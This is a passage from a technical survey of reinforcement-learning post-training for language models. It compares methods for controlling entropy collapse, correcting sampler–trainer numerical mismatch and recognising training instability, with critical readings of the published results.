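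When the vocabulary is large, an entropy bonus favours spreading a little probability over many irrelevant tokens rather than giving it to one good alternative. Suppose 1% of the probability moves away from the most likely token. That 1% contributes 0.046 nats to the entropy if it all goes to one alternative, but 0.165 if it spreads evenly over 150,000 tokens. A 1% chance of noise at each position puts about ten stray tokens into a 1,000-token response, and the verifier's rewards discourage these tokens only when they appear in failed rollouts.

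*SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three strengths of the entropy bonus on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy over seven mathematics tests was 51.7%, 51.1% and 47.2% with β at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, against 51.6% for plain GRPO. Xu and colleagues used 0.01 on the same model, and entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps while responses became much longer. The best checkpoint from that run had a higher average accuracy than GRPO (47.8% against 45.5%), but the additional entropy had not produced additional solutions on AIME 2024, where its pass@32 was 50.1% against 59.8% for GRPO, a difference of about three problems.

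A small entropy bonus may still help with calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that GRPO made a model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the confidence gap between them. Bonuses of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced this effect, and a negative bonus made it stronger.

In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) name two practical drawbacks of the entropy bonus. The downward pressure on entropy varies during training, so a fixed coefficient β cannot suit the whole run. Computing the bonus exactly also means keeping the logits of the entire vocabulary in memory.

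### Adjusting the push as entropy moves

A feedback rule solves the first problem. *Revisiting Entropy* tested an adaptive bonus that is active only while entropy is below a target. Its coefficient grows by a fixed step whenever entropy is below the target and shrinks by the same step otherwise. With the target set to 0.366, the model's entropy before training, mean@64 was 45.4% and pass@64 was 73.8%, compared with 45.0% and 71.3% for GRPO. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target while accuracy kept rising. A policy can therefore improve without using up its entropy, although the curve Cui and colleagues fitted to runs without entropy control might suggest otherwise.

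ADAPO, from Petrenko and colleagues, applies feedback to the upper clipping bound. It keeps ε_low at 0.2 and starts ε_high at 0.28. After each iteration, it multiplies ε_high by 1.05 if entropy is below its starting value and by 0.95 if it is above, within limits of 0.20 and 0.32. Here are six steps for a run whose entropy started at 0.30:

| Measured entropy | Compared with 0.30 | New ε_high |
|---|---|---|
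| 0.27 | below | 0.294 |
| 0.25 | below | 0.309 |
| 0.26 | below | 0.320 (limit) |
| 0.31 | above | 0.304 |
| 0.33 | above | 0.289 |
| 0.29 | below | 0.303 |

Three low readings in a row raise ε_high from its starting value to its upper limit, and ten high readings lower it from the upper limit to the lower limit. The adjustment doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so entropies of 0.29 and 0.05 lead to the same change. The range of ε_high is also narrow. At the upper limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.0132 in one batch, compared with 0.0128 under Clip-Higher. If entropy keeps falling after ε_high reaches that limit, ADAPO cannot respond further. It also has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

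Rounding can interfere with any rule that relies on the clipping bounds. Many training programs round log-probabilities to BF16, a 16-bit number format. Near −4.6, the log-probability of a 1% token, BF16 values are 1/32 apart, so a ratio computed from two rounded values can be off by about 3%. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding made tokens hit the upper bound more often and the lower bound less often, which lowers entropy. When they removed this rounding and trained in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on one benchmark rose quickly instead of collapsing. It therefore makes sense to fix rounding errors before adding an entropy controller.

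Their other method, REPO, changes the advantages instead of the bounds:

new advantage = advantage − β × (log π + H)

One version, REPO-D, sets β in proportion to the expected fall in entropy. It is equivalent to an entropy bonus but saves memory because it needs only the sampled tokens' probabilities. The tested version, REPO-R, sets β to the size of the advantage times an adjustable strength, ζ. With ζ at its maximum of 0.05 and initial advantages of +1 for correct tokens and −1 for wrong ones, the rare correct token's advantage rises to 1.21, the common token's falls to 0.99 and the wrong token's penalty shrinks to −0.90. REPO-R thus rewards rare successes more, but it also penalizes rare mistakes less.

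ζ starts at 0.001, doubles while entropy is below its starting value and halves while it is above. It reaches the maximum after six doublings. From there, nine halvings take it below its minimum size, where its sign flips so that it can push entropy down. REPO-R reacts faster than ADAPO and has more room, and it works with one update per batch.

Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that an agent completes by calling software tools. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while entropy under DAPO sometimes rose unchecked. REPO-R and ADAPO kept entropy steady, and REPO-R scored higher than GRPO and ADAPO higher than DAPO. The best overall results came from RLOO, a simpler algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no entropy control. The 32-billion-parameter model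 trained with RLOO solved 79% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones.

The paper also reports that checkpoints with more cumulative entropy are more accurate. This is weak evidence for a causal link, because both quantities tend to grow as a run goes on. In a more convincing test, the team took models trained on mathematics and trained them further on AppWorld, and took models trained on AppWorld and trained them further on mathematics, with three seeds each. Models first trained with GRPO learned poorly in the second stage, while those first trained with DAPO or REPO-R kept exploring and did better.

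### Learning from successes at another temperature

SCOPE-RL raises entropy by giving the policy additional correct responses to imitate. For every 4,096 ordinary rollouts, it samples 64 more at a temperature of

T = 1 + target entropy − current entropy

limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. It discards the wrong responses and makes the tokens of the correct ones more likely. If the target is 0.5 and entropy has fallen to 0.3, the temperature is 1.2. If entropy has risen to 0.6, the temperature is 0.9.

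In the three-token example, the rare token accounts for 1.1% of correct samples at a temperature of 1 and 2.3% at 1.2. Imitating the samples drawn at 1.2 raises the rare token's probability, while the filter, which an entropy bonus lacks, removes the wrong token. The method deliberately omits the correction for the different sampling temperature. When Wang and colleagues added the correction, entropy declined again, so the control over entropy comes from the bias that omitting it introduces.

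Their ablations show that the filter and the temperature keep entropy within range only when used together. With the temperature fixed at 1, entropy fell to 0.018. When the method also learned from the failed extra responses, entropy fell almost as far. When it learned from only the failed ones, entropy rose to 7.2 by step 250.

SCOPE-RL beat GRPO in average accuracy over seven tests, by 3.2 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2.1 on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0 on Qwen3-4B. Its lead over the best competing method was between 1.2 and 1.6 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, SCOPE-RL's pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was 86.7%, compared with 73.3% for GRPO and 80.0% for the base model. Lucky guesses could explain part of that lead, and at 512 attempts SCOPE-RL was slightly below the base model on the same test.

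Wang and colleagues also varied the target entropy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Targets of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 gave average scores of 53.0%, 54.8%, 53.5% and 53.1%, which they interpret as an optimum at moderate entropy. But over half of the difference between 0.25 and 0.50 comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2025. All four targets beat GRPO, so keeping entropy up seems to matter more than the exact level.

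### Does it matter which tokens the method selects?

Cui and colleagues' two methods act on the few tokens with high covariance between log-probability and advantage. Clip-Cov removes the gradients of some of them, and KL-Cov restrains them with a KL penalty. A token's covariance is

(log π − average log π) × (advantage − average advantage)

with both averages taken over the batch.

A token's covariance is positive if the token is likely and in a successful rollout, or unlikely and in a failed one, but it can be much larger in the second case. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.19 and the average advantage is zero. A near-certain token with an advantage of +1.73 has a covariance of 0.33, while a token with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of −0.58 has a covariance of 2.6. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of failed and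 repaired runs, Verma (2026) applied Clip-Cov to tokens with a covariance between 1 and 5. Verma describes these tokens as confident choices that training is reinforcing further. The arithmetic suggests that, at low entropy, they are mostly unlikely tokens that training is about to suppress, in which case Clip-Cov would resemble a lower clip that protects very few tokens. Verma's setting removes at most two token gradients in 10,000, or about one for every five 1,000-token responses.

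*Revisiting Entropy* tested whether covariance is a useful way to select tokens by including a control run that removed the gradients of a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages. The table compares this control with other methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first two columns are averages over five mathematics tests. All runs made four updates per batch except where stated.

| Method | Mean@64 | Pass@64 | Mean@64, programming | Final entropy |
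|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 | 0.018 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 | 0.118 |
| Random tokens | 44.9 | 73.1 | 8.8 | 0.058 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 | 0.209 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5 | 74.4 | 7.6 | 0.197 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 7.2 | 0.197 |
| Reweighted successes, target 0.2 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 6.9 | 0.187 |

The random control matched Clip-Cov in accuracy, but Clip-Cov kept much more entropy and had 2.7 points more coverage. Three AIME problems account for 2.0 of those points. The control also removes tokens only from successful rollouts, so it differs from Clip-Cov in more than randomness. A cleaner control would remove random tokens with the same probabilities and the same sign of advantage as those Clip-Cov removes. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that selecting tokens by covariance improves accuracy, and only weak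 evidence that it improves coverage.

The runs in the last four rows ended at almost the same entropy, between 0.19 and 0.21, but their coverage ranged from 72.1% to 75.8% and their accuracy from 43.1% to 45.7%. The adaptive bonus, the only one of the four methods that ignores which tokens were rewarded, had the lowest coverage and accuracy. These are single runs, but the result fits the problem with entropy bonuses described above.

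The last row, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, is the study's own method. It multiplies the loss on tokens from successful rollouts by a weight between 0 and 1, which rises by 0.05 when entropy is above the target and falls by 0.05 when it is below. The weight works because successful and failed rollouts affect entropy very differently. Entropy ended at 0.015 when training used only successes and at 0.88 when it used only failures.

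### Small corrections to the balance

STARE, from Luo and colleagues, gives more weight to surprising tokens in successful rollouts. When a batch's average entropy is below a target of 0.3, it ranks the tokens from those rollouts by −log π and multiplies the advantages of the top 10% by 1.1. A second version also multiplies the advantages of the most surprising 10% of tokens in failed rollouts by 0.9.

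Such a small weight is enough because the updates that raise entropy nearly cancel those that lower it. Luo and colleagues prove that they would cancel exactly, on average, if a token's advantage were unrelated to its probability. Suppose the updates in a batch lower entropy by 100 units and raise it by 97, with 60 of the 97 coming from surprising tokens in successful rollouts. Weighting those tokens by 1 + 3/60, or 1.05, adds the missing 3 units and stops the fall.

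The same near-balance makes a fixed weight risky. Without the target, a weight of 1.01 slowed the fall in entropy, 1.05 made entropy rise steadily, and 2 made it diverge. With the target, every weight tested from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near 0.3.

The next table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests. The baseline is GRPO with dynamic sampling and, like STARE, makes one update per batch.

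| Model | GRPO with dynamic sampling | STARE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with tools | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.1 | 60.7 |

STARE's gains of 3.4 to 5.9 points on six set-ups are unlikely to be luck, even with one score for each. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the baseline's accuracy on AIME peaked around step 1,000, after its entropy had collapsed, while STARE kept improving until step 5,000, so part of its advantage comes from being able to use a longer run. STARE's pass@32 was also higher throughout. The paper lists larger leads over other methods, but most of those methods' scores come from other teams' papers.

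OPEFO, from Xu and colleagues, balances all the updates in a batch. It estimates how much each token's update will change entropy, then adds up the rises (R) and the falls (F) separately. It multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, where

λ = (F − R) / (F + R)

If F is 6 and R is 4, then λ is 0.2, and both sides become 4.8. OPEFO has no target level. It is designed to keep entropy where it is, so it cannot restore entropy that a run has already lost, and small estimation errors can add up to a slow drift.

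With one update per batch, OPEFO averaged 52.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 51.9% on Qwen3-4B-Base, while GRPO averaged 50.1% on both. OPEFO's coverage exceeded GRPO's by a third of a problem on AIME 2024 and about two thirds of a problem on AIME 2025. Xu and colleagues chose every method's checkpoint by its average on the test problems, which inflates all the scores.

The explanation for these gains is incomplete. Over the first model's run, λ averaged 0.001, so a typical update changed by about a tenth of a percent. Fixing λ at 0.001 gave 49.8%. The paper presents this as an improvement because its ablation table lists 45.5%, the score of GRPO with eight updates, as the one-update baseline. The correct baseline is 50.1%, so a fixed λ brought no gain. Either the variation of λ within the run matters a great deal, or some of the 2.3-point gain is due to chance in a single run.

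### Five runs of a search agent

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns, and tried a different form of entropy control in each of five versions:

| Run | Entropy control | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps |
| v2 | Large entropy bonus | Exploded into incoherent text |
| v3 | Smaller entropy bonus | Never settled |
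| v4 | Clip-Higher | Collapsed later than in v1 |
| v5 | Clip-Cov | Reached about 0.73, then drifted to about 0.64 by step 750 |

In v1, nothing crashed, but the rollouts in each group became similar and learning stalled. In v2, the large bonus outweighed the rewards. Verma gives two accounts of v3. In one, the pressure towards collapse returned, and in the other, entropy exploded more slowly after a temporary peak in accuracy. Both fit the explanation that a constant bonus cannot balance a pressure that changes over time. Clip-Higher does not respond to the level of entropy either, and Verma warns that v4 looked stable long enough to pass a short test.

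Version v5 finally kept entropy within a range, but the entropy was more than three times v1's starting value and drifted slowly downward. Verma first described the result as an equilibrium at 0.73, then corrected that description when later data showed the drift. The published curve interpolates between a few logged values, so it is better evidence for the range than for the shrinking oscillations it shows.

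It's unclear how much of this is due to Clip-Cov, because v5 also used an upper clipping bound of 1.28 and a reward that credits good search behaviour only when the answer is correct. In an ablation without Clip-Cov, entropy also did not collapse, although accuracy fluctuated.

Accuracy is harder to judge than entropy. At step 750, v5 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, but the test used only about 36 questions, so the margin of error is around 16 points. Two evaluations with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%. Their averages over all the benchmarks also differ (30.8% and 23.1%), and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. Both evaluations rank v5 first among the five versions, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the scores.

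Clip-Cov also stabilised a 14-billion-parameter coding agent. Without it, the agent's entropy had fallen from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps. The last of six versions stayed stable for 146 steps but did not learn. Verma concludes that the tasks were too hard for the model, and controlling entropy cannot help if no rollout succeeds.

### What stable entropy is worth

Much of the benefit that these studies report disappears when the baseline makes one update per batch. Xu and colleagues raised GRPO's average on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 45.5% to 50.1% by making one update instead of eight and using a higher learning rate. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, with eight updates, reached 50.7% and 50.5%. Entropy still collapsed in the one-update runs, so most of the accuracy gain came without any gain in entropy. The success of RLOO on AppWorld and the coverage of the one-update run in *Revisiting Entropy* support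 the same conclusion. STARE has the best evidence of a gain over this stronger baseline, followed by OPEFO.

Holding entropy up can also lower accuracy outside the training domain. In *Revisiting Entropy*, the four methods that ended with an entropy near 0.2 scored 7% to 8% on programming, compared with 12.4% for the collapsed GRPO run. Pass@64 on programming was about the same for all of them, so the higher-entropy models could still solve the problems, but less reliably. A short final stage with weaker entropy control might restore some of that reliability, but none of these studies tried it.

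Entropy control seems most useful for long runs and for models that will be trained further. It may not be worth the effort for a short run that only needs reliable answers. If a run with one update per batch still collapses and loses coverage, STARE with its default settings is a reasonable first choice. If the training system needs several updates per batch, ADAPO and Clip-Cov are both options. ADAPO takes only a few extra lines of code. Clip-Cov had the best coverage in the comparison above, although it broke down in one of Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs.

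Entropy targets don't transfer between set-ups. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with an entropy of about 0.25 in Xu and colleagues' runs and 0.37 in those reported in *Revisiting Entropy*. A trainer should measure the starting value with the run's own prompts and sampling settings, use it as the first target, and compare it with one higher and one lower target on held-out mean@k and pass@k. The trainer should also log the quantity the controller adjusts. For example, if ADAPO's ε_high stays at 0.32 for dozens of steps, the controller has reached its limit, and entropy may already be falling.

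## Recognising and stopping instability

The remedies for exploration collapse mostly protect unlikely tokens, which also have the least reliable importance ratios. Suppose the training program overestimates a token's probability by 0.0005. If the token was sampled at a probability of 0.9, the ratio is wrong by less than 0.1%, but if it was sampled at 0.0005, the ratio is 2 and the algorithm wrongly doubles the token's gradient. Old rollouts and numerical differences between the sampling and training software both cause such errors, and ordinary clipping leaves some of them unchanged.

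### Why rare tokens have noisy ratios

Let q be a token's probability under the sampler and p its probability under the policy being trained. Averaged over the sampler's choices at one position, the ratio p/q is exactly 1, and its variance is

Σ (p − q)² / q

For an error of a given size, a token's contribution to this sum is inversely proportional to its sampling probability, so a token with probability 0.0005 contributes 1,800 times as much as one with probability 0.9.

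In practice, errors are not the same size at every probability, because they arise in the logits. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact relation

ratio − 1 = (1 − p) × (e^ε − 1)

where ε is the difference between the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), that the two programs give the token. They measured ε on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The typical size of ε hardly depended on how confident the model was. The table compares the two kinds of error:

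| Sampler's probability | Ratio after an error of 0.0005 | Contribution to variance, relative to the first row | Ratio after a log-odds shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0006 | 1 | 1.010 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 9 | 1.094 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 90 | 1.104 |
| 0.0005 | 2 | 1,800 | 1.105 |

The last column is more realistic. A rare token's ratio is about ten times as noisy as a common token's, but the noise levels off once the probability is below about 0.1. A ratio of 2 or more therefore requires a large shift in the logits, either from an occasional large discrepancy between the programs or from drift over many updates.

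### Stale rollouts

The relation also holds when ε comes from training. If 64 updates each raise a token's log-odds by 0.02, the total shift is 1.28, so the ratio is 3.5 for a token sampled at 0.01 and only 1.08 for one sampled at 0.9. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) varies this drift by changing how many updates the trainer makes before it copies its weights to the sampler. More updates let the two policies move further apart.

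Remedies for stale rollouts and for numerical differences are not interchangeable. Clipping was designed for stale rollouts, and BAPO adapts the clipping bounds to them. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) found that clipping and other corrections for stale rollouts fail against numerical differences, and they propose a correction that uses no ratios. A token's score is the gradient of its log-probability. Scores average to zero when the policy samples its own tokens, but not when a different policy samples them. The nonzero average adds a drift to the update that is unrelated to which tokens succeeded, so score centering subtracts it. However, *Regularized Score Centering* reports that score centering can degrade as rollouts age.

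To tell the two sources apart, a trainer can log three probabilities for each token: the sampler's, the training program's at the same weights, and the current policy's. The overall ratio then splits into two factors:

current / sampler = (current / recomputed) × (recomputed / sampler)

The first factor measures staleness. The second would always be 1 if the two programs agreed, so its spread measures the numerical mismatch.

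### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Sampling programs such as vLLM are built for speed, so they add numbers in a different order from the training program and round them differently. As a result, the same weights give slightly different probabilities. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different subnetwork. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average difference in log-probability, but for some tokens the difference was close to 1, which means the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

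To test whether numerical mismatch matters, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. The main comparison used Qwen3-30B-A3B with one update per batch, which rules out staleness. With vLLM as the sampler, training reward began to fall after step 280, dropping from 0.574 to 0.255, while with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.753. Only the sampler differed, so this is strong evidence that numerical mismatch alone can ruin a run.

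How often the mismatch does so is less clear. Marek and Ryabinin struggled to find ordinary set-ups in which it was severe enough to distinguish between the best corrections within a few GPU-hours, so they used set-ups that made it deliberately severe. A short test may therefore miss a problem that would ruin a long run.

The usual log of KL divergence can also miss a disagreement between the training program and the sampler, because it compares the training program with itself. In a GRPO run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and recomputed probabilities, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the logged divergence stayed almost flat. Reward partly recovered, then collapsed to almost zero after step 1,665. Using the sampler's own probabilities in the ratio avoided the final collapse, but reward still dropped to about 0.4, compared with 0.93 for VeXact.

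### Reducing the mismatch with higher precision

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to the BF16 number format, which rounds more coarsely than FP16. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. FP16 covers a narrower range, so very small gradients can round to zero, but standard training libraries prevent this by scaling the loss up and the gradients back down. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

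The team tested this on the same model and 1,460 solvable problems as in the CISPO test described earlier:

| Set-up | Highest training accuracy (%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, BF16 | 73 | Collapsed |
| GRPO with capped token ratios, BF16 | 82 | Collapsed later |
| GRPO with masking of whole responses, BF16 | 95 | Stable but slow |
| FP16 for sampling and training | 99 | Stable |

In a second training framework, the two runs that collapsed had reached 84% and 88% beforehand, so software details affect how soon a run fails. Training in BF16 and sampling in 32-bit precision was also stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long.

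FP16 made much less difference when Yu, Zhao and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school problems, raising average accuracy by at most 0.3 points. One reason may be that higher precision reduces routing disagreements but doesn't eliminate them. The experiments also measured different things, since a method can prevent a late collapse without raising the score of a run that would have stayed stable anyway. FP16 is still worth trying first because it requires only a small configuration change.

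### Correcting the remaining mismatch

Corrections multiply each token's gradient by the mismatch ratio, which is the token's recomputed probability divided by its probability under the sampler. Using the exact ratio removes the bias at each token, but a few huge values can dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps the ratio at a constant such as 2. Masking instead drops tokens with extreme ratios, as in IcePop, or drops whole responses.

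Yu, Zhao and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which caps the ratio at 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p). The cap is 1.23 for a token at 0.9 and 3.28 for one at 0.01, so it tolerates the larger swings that are normal for rare tokens. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with the standard deviation over three seeds:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
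|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 ± 0.4 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 68.5 ± 0.3 |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 0.3 |
| IcePop | 34.2 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 0.7 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

CIS came first on all three models, but it led IcePop by only 0.4 to 0.9 points, or about two standard errors at most. The ablations on the smallest model gave clearer results. A fixed cap of 1.13 affected about as many tokens as CIS, yet accuracy fell to 8.9% because the cap mostly affected unlikely tokens. Accuracy fell to 6.0% when the team also raised very small ratios. Ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance, so raising the small ones adds bias and removes almost no variance.

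The evidence on TIS is mixed. In the DPPO experiments, Qi and colleagues found that TIS made runs collapse sooner, and they suspect that it weakens the gradients of rare tokens too much. In the VeXact experiments, training stayed close to the mismatch-free run when TIS was combined with a second rule that rejects any response whose accumulated mismatch is too large. The second rule is useful because small errors add up. If each token's log-probability has an independent error of 0.01, the typical error in the total is 0.32 after 1,000 tokens and 1.0 after 10,000.

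Qi and colleagues also found that the clipping rule should measure how far a token's probability has moved from the sampler's probability. When they measured from the recomputed probability instead, even DPPO became unstable. Skipping the recomputation also reduces the computation needed for training by about a quarter, but the VeXact results show that it doesn't remove the mismatch. For mixture-of-experts models, *FP8-RL* (2026) also lists routing replay, which records the subnetworks used in sampling and makes the training program use the same ones.

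### Penalties without an upper limit

Ordinary clipping sets no upper limit on the probability ratio of a penalised token that has become more likely. GRPO penalises every token in a failed response, so such a token may well be useful.

Dual clipping, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2020 for a video-game agent, caps the ratio when the advantage is negative, usually at 3. ABC-GRPO, from *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026), restricts every ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 before multiplying it by the advantage. For a token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 5, the term in the objective is −5 under GRPO, −3 under dual clipping and −1.2 under ABC-GRPO.

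Once a term reaches its cap, both methods cancel the penalty entirely rather than making it milder, because the capped term is constant and has no gradient. ABC-GRPO also removes the gradient that would push a rewarded token's ratio back up after it drops below 0.8. PPO deliberately keeps both corrective gradients, and ASPO strengthens the second.

Liu and Chen trained Qwen3-4B-Base with four updates per batch. The scores are averages over three competition tests with 100 problems in total:

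| Method | Mean@64 | Pass@64 | Steady entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5 | 59.4 | 0.036 |
| Dual clipping, cap of 3 | 34.5 | 61.7 | 0.032 |
| DAPO | 36.5 | 69.5 | – |
| GRPO with a cap of 1.2 on penalised tokens | 37.7 | 67.2 | – |
| ABC-GRPO | 38.3 | 70.3 | 0.39 |
| ABC-GRPO, cap on penalised tokens raised to 1.3 | 33.7 | – | 0.045 |
| ABC-GRPO, floor on rewarded tokens lowered to 0.7 | 30.6 | – | 0.776 |

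ABC-GRPO solved ten more problems at least once than GRPO did, and it kept about eleven times as much entropy. Its lead over DAPO was one problem and 1.8 points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

Liu and Chen's own results are evidence against their claim that a few extreme ratios, the largest about 40, caused the collapse under GRPO. Entropy still collapsed with dual clipping, which cancels every penalty with a ratio above 3, and with a cap of 1.3, which removes all the extreme cases. If the benefit of ABC-GRPO is real, it must come mainly from ratios between 1.2 and 1.3. The analysis by Park and colleagues suggests a mechanism, since only tokens with a probability below 0.83 can reach a ratio of 1.2, and cancelling penalties on unlikely tokens raises entropy.

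The sharp change between 1.2 and 1.3 is still surprising, and each setting had only one run. The run with a bound of 0.1 on all sides crashed, as did most of the runs with asymmetric settings. A loose dual clip is a reasonable safeguard against extreme ratios, but ABC-GRPO needs repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

The DPPO experiments pointed instead to large drops in the probability of likely tokens, but they started from an algorithm with no clipping. GRPO's lower clipping bound already blocks the penalties that cause such drops if it uses the sampler's probabilities, so each finding can hold for the algorithm it was tested on. CISPO lacks that protection, and it was the only method that diverged in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, at step 215 on a 30-billion-parameter model.

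### A run that stopped giving answers

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu and colleagues describe the sudden collapse of a 7-billion-parameter model during training with Clip-Cov. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% by step 4,000, and stayed near zero. Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

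Once nearly every response fails, GRPO-style training can't repair the damage. At a success rate of 0.2%, only 1.6% of groups of eight contain a correct response, and all the others have zero advantages. Clip-Cov didn't help either, because most updates around the failure contained no tokens for it to act on. Long and short failures received the same reward, so the reward did not push the policy toward shorter responses.

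The original trigger of the failure is unknown. The 3-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run finished normally with the best accuracy of its group, so one failure is weak evidence against Clip-Cov. But the failure shows that a run can fail abruptly after thousands of apparently healthy steps.

### Limiting the change in the whole distribution

The importance ratio covers only the sampled token, so the rest of the distribution can change without affecting it. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four tokens whose probabilities change from 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0 to 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. The first token's ratio is 0.96, well within the usual bounds, but entropy rises from 0.422 to 0.666.

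Entropy Ratio Clipping (ERC) divides the new entropy at each position by the old entropy and drops the token's gradient if the ratio is outside 0.95 to 1.05. Here the ratio is 1.58, so ERC would drop the gradient. ERC works alongside ordinary clipping. In the ERC paper's runs, it dropped the gradients of about 20% of tokens, compared with 0.02% for ordinary clipping.

Most of the removed tokens were at positions where the model was already confident, because ERC measures the relative change in entropy. With two possible tokens, ERC blocks a change in one token's probability from 99.9% to 99.88%, which raises entropy by 17%, but allows a change from 50% to 55%, which lowers entropy by less than 1%. ERC therefore restricts tokens such as mathematical symbols and leaves most uncertain choices unrestricted.

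Adding ERC to DAPO raised average accuracy over six mathematics tests from 53.4% to 55.1% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 65.3% to 66.2% on a 7-billion-parameter one. Adding it to GPPO, which keeps gradients beyond the clipping bounds, raised the larger model's average from 64.1% to 66.3%. Entropy and gradient norms also fluctuated less. The accuracy gains are modest and rest on one score per setting, so the smoother training curves are the better reason to use ERC.

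ERC limits change only partly. If two tokens swap probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, entropy stays the same and ERC does nothing. The reference also moves with each batch, so a 5% fall in entropy in every batch would leave only 8% of it after 50 batches. Like ordinary clipping, ERC has no effect on the first update of a batch if the same program computes both entropies.

### Reading the symptoms

Average reward often falls only after other signs of instability have appeared. *RAGEN* (2025), a study of agents that act over several turns, found that the spread of rewards often became unstable before the average fell. In one task, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, while average reward peaked at step 120. In another, both fell together near step 10, so the spread doesn't always give early warning. *RAGEN-2* (2026) recommends tracking the variance of rewards within each prompt, which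 takes almost no extra compute. This variance was only weakly correlated with entropy and response length, so tracking those two doesn't replace measuring it.

A growing gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities is another early sign of instability. In tests by Qi, Liu and colleagues, the gap grew before every collapse but stayed bounded in the stable runs. For mixture-of-experts models, Verma also suggests checking the largest ratio and how evenly the model uses its subnetworks.

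| Symptom | Likely causes | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm spikes, reward holds | A few extreme ratios or advantages | Inspect the largest values; cap ratios on penalised tokens; lower the learning rate |
| Gradient norm spikes, reward falls | Updates have damaged the policy | Stop and return to a checkpoint |
| Gradient norm shrinks towards zero | Few groups with mixed outcomes | Count all-correct and all-wrong groups; change the prompts |
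| Sampler–trainer gap grows | Numerical mismatch | Use FP16; then TIS with rejection of whole responses; for mixture-of-experts models, routing replay |
| Entropy falls quickly, pass@k falls | Too many updates per batch, or a tight upper bound | Make fewer updates; raise ε_high to 0.28 |
| Entropy climbs, mean@k falls | A large entropy bonus, a tight lower bound, or unequal budgets in RIPO | Reduce the bonus; restore ε_low to 0.2; equalise the budgets |
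| Responses reach the length limit, fewer contain answers | Repetition or incoherent text | Stop; read the rollouts; return to a checkpoint and add a gradual length penalty |
| Clipped share rises during a run | Stale rollouts or a high learning rate | Update the sampler more often; lower the learning rate |
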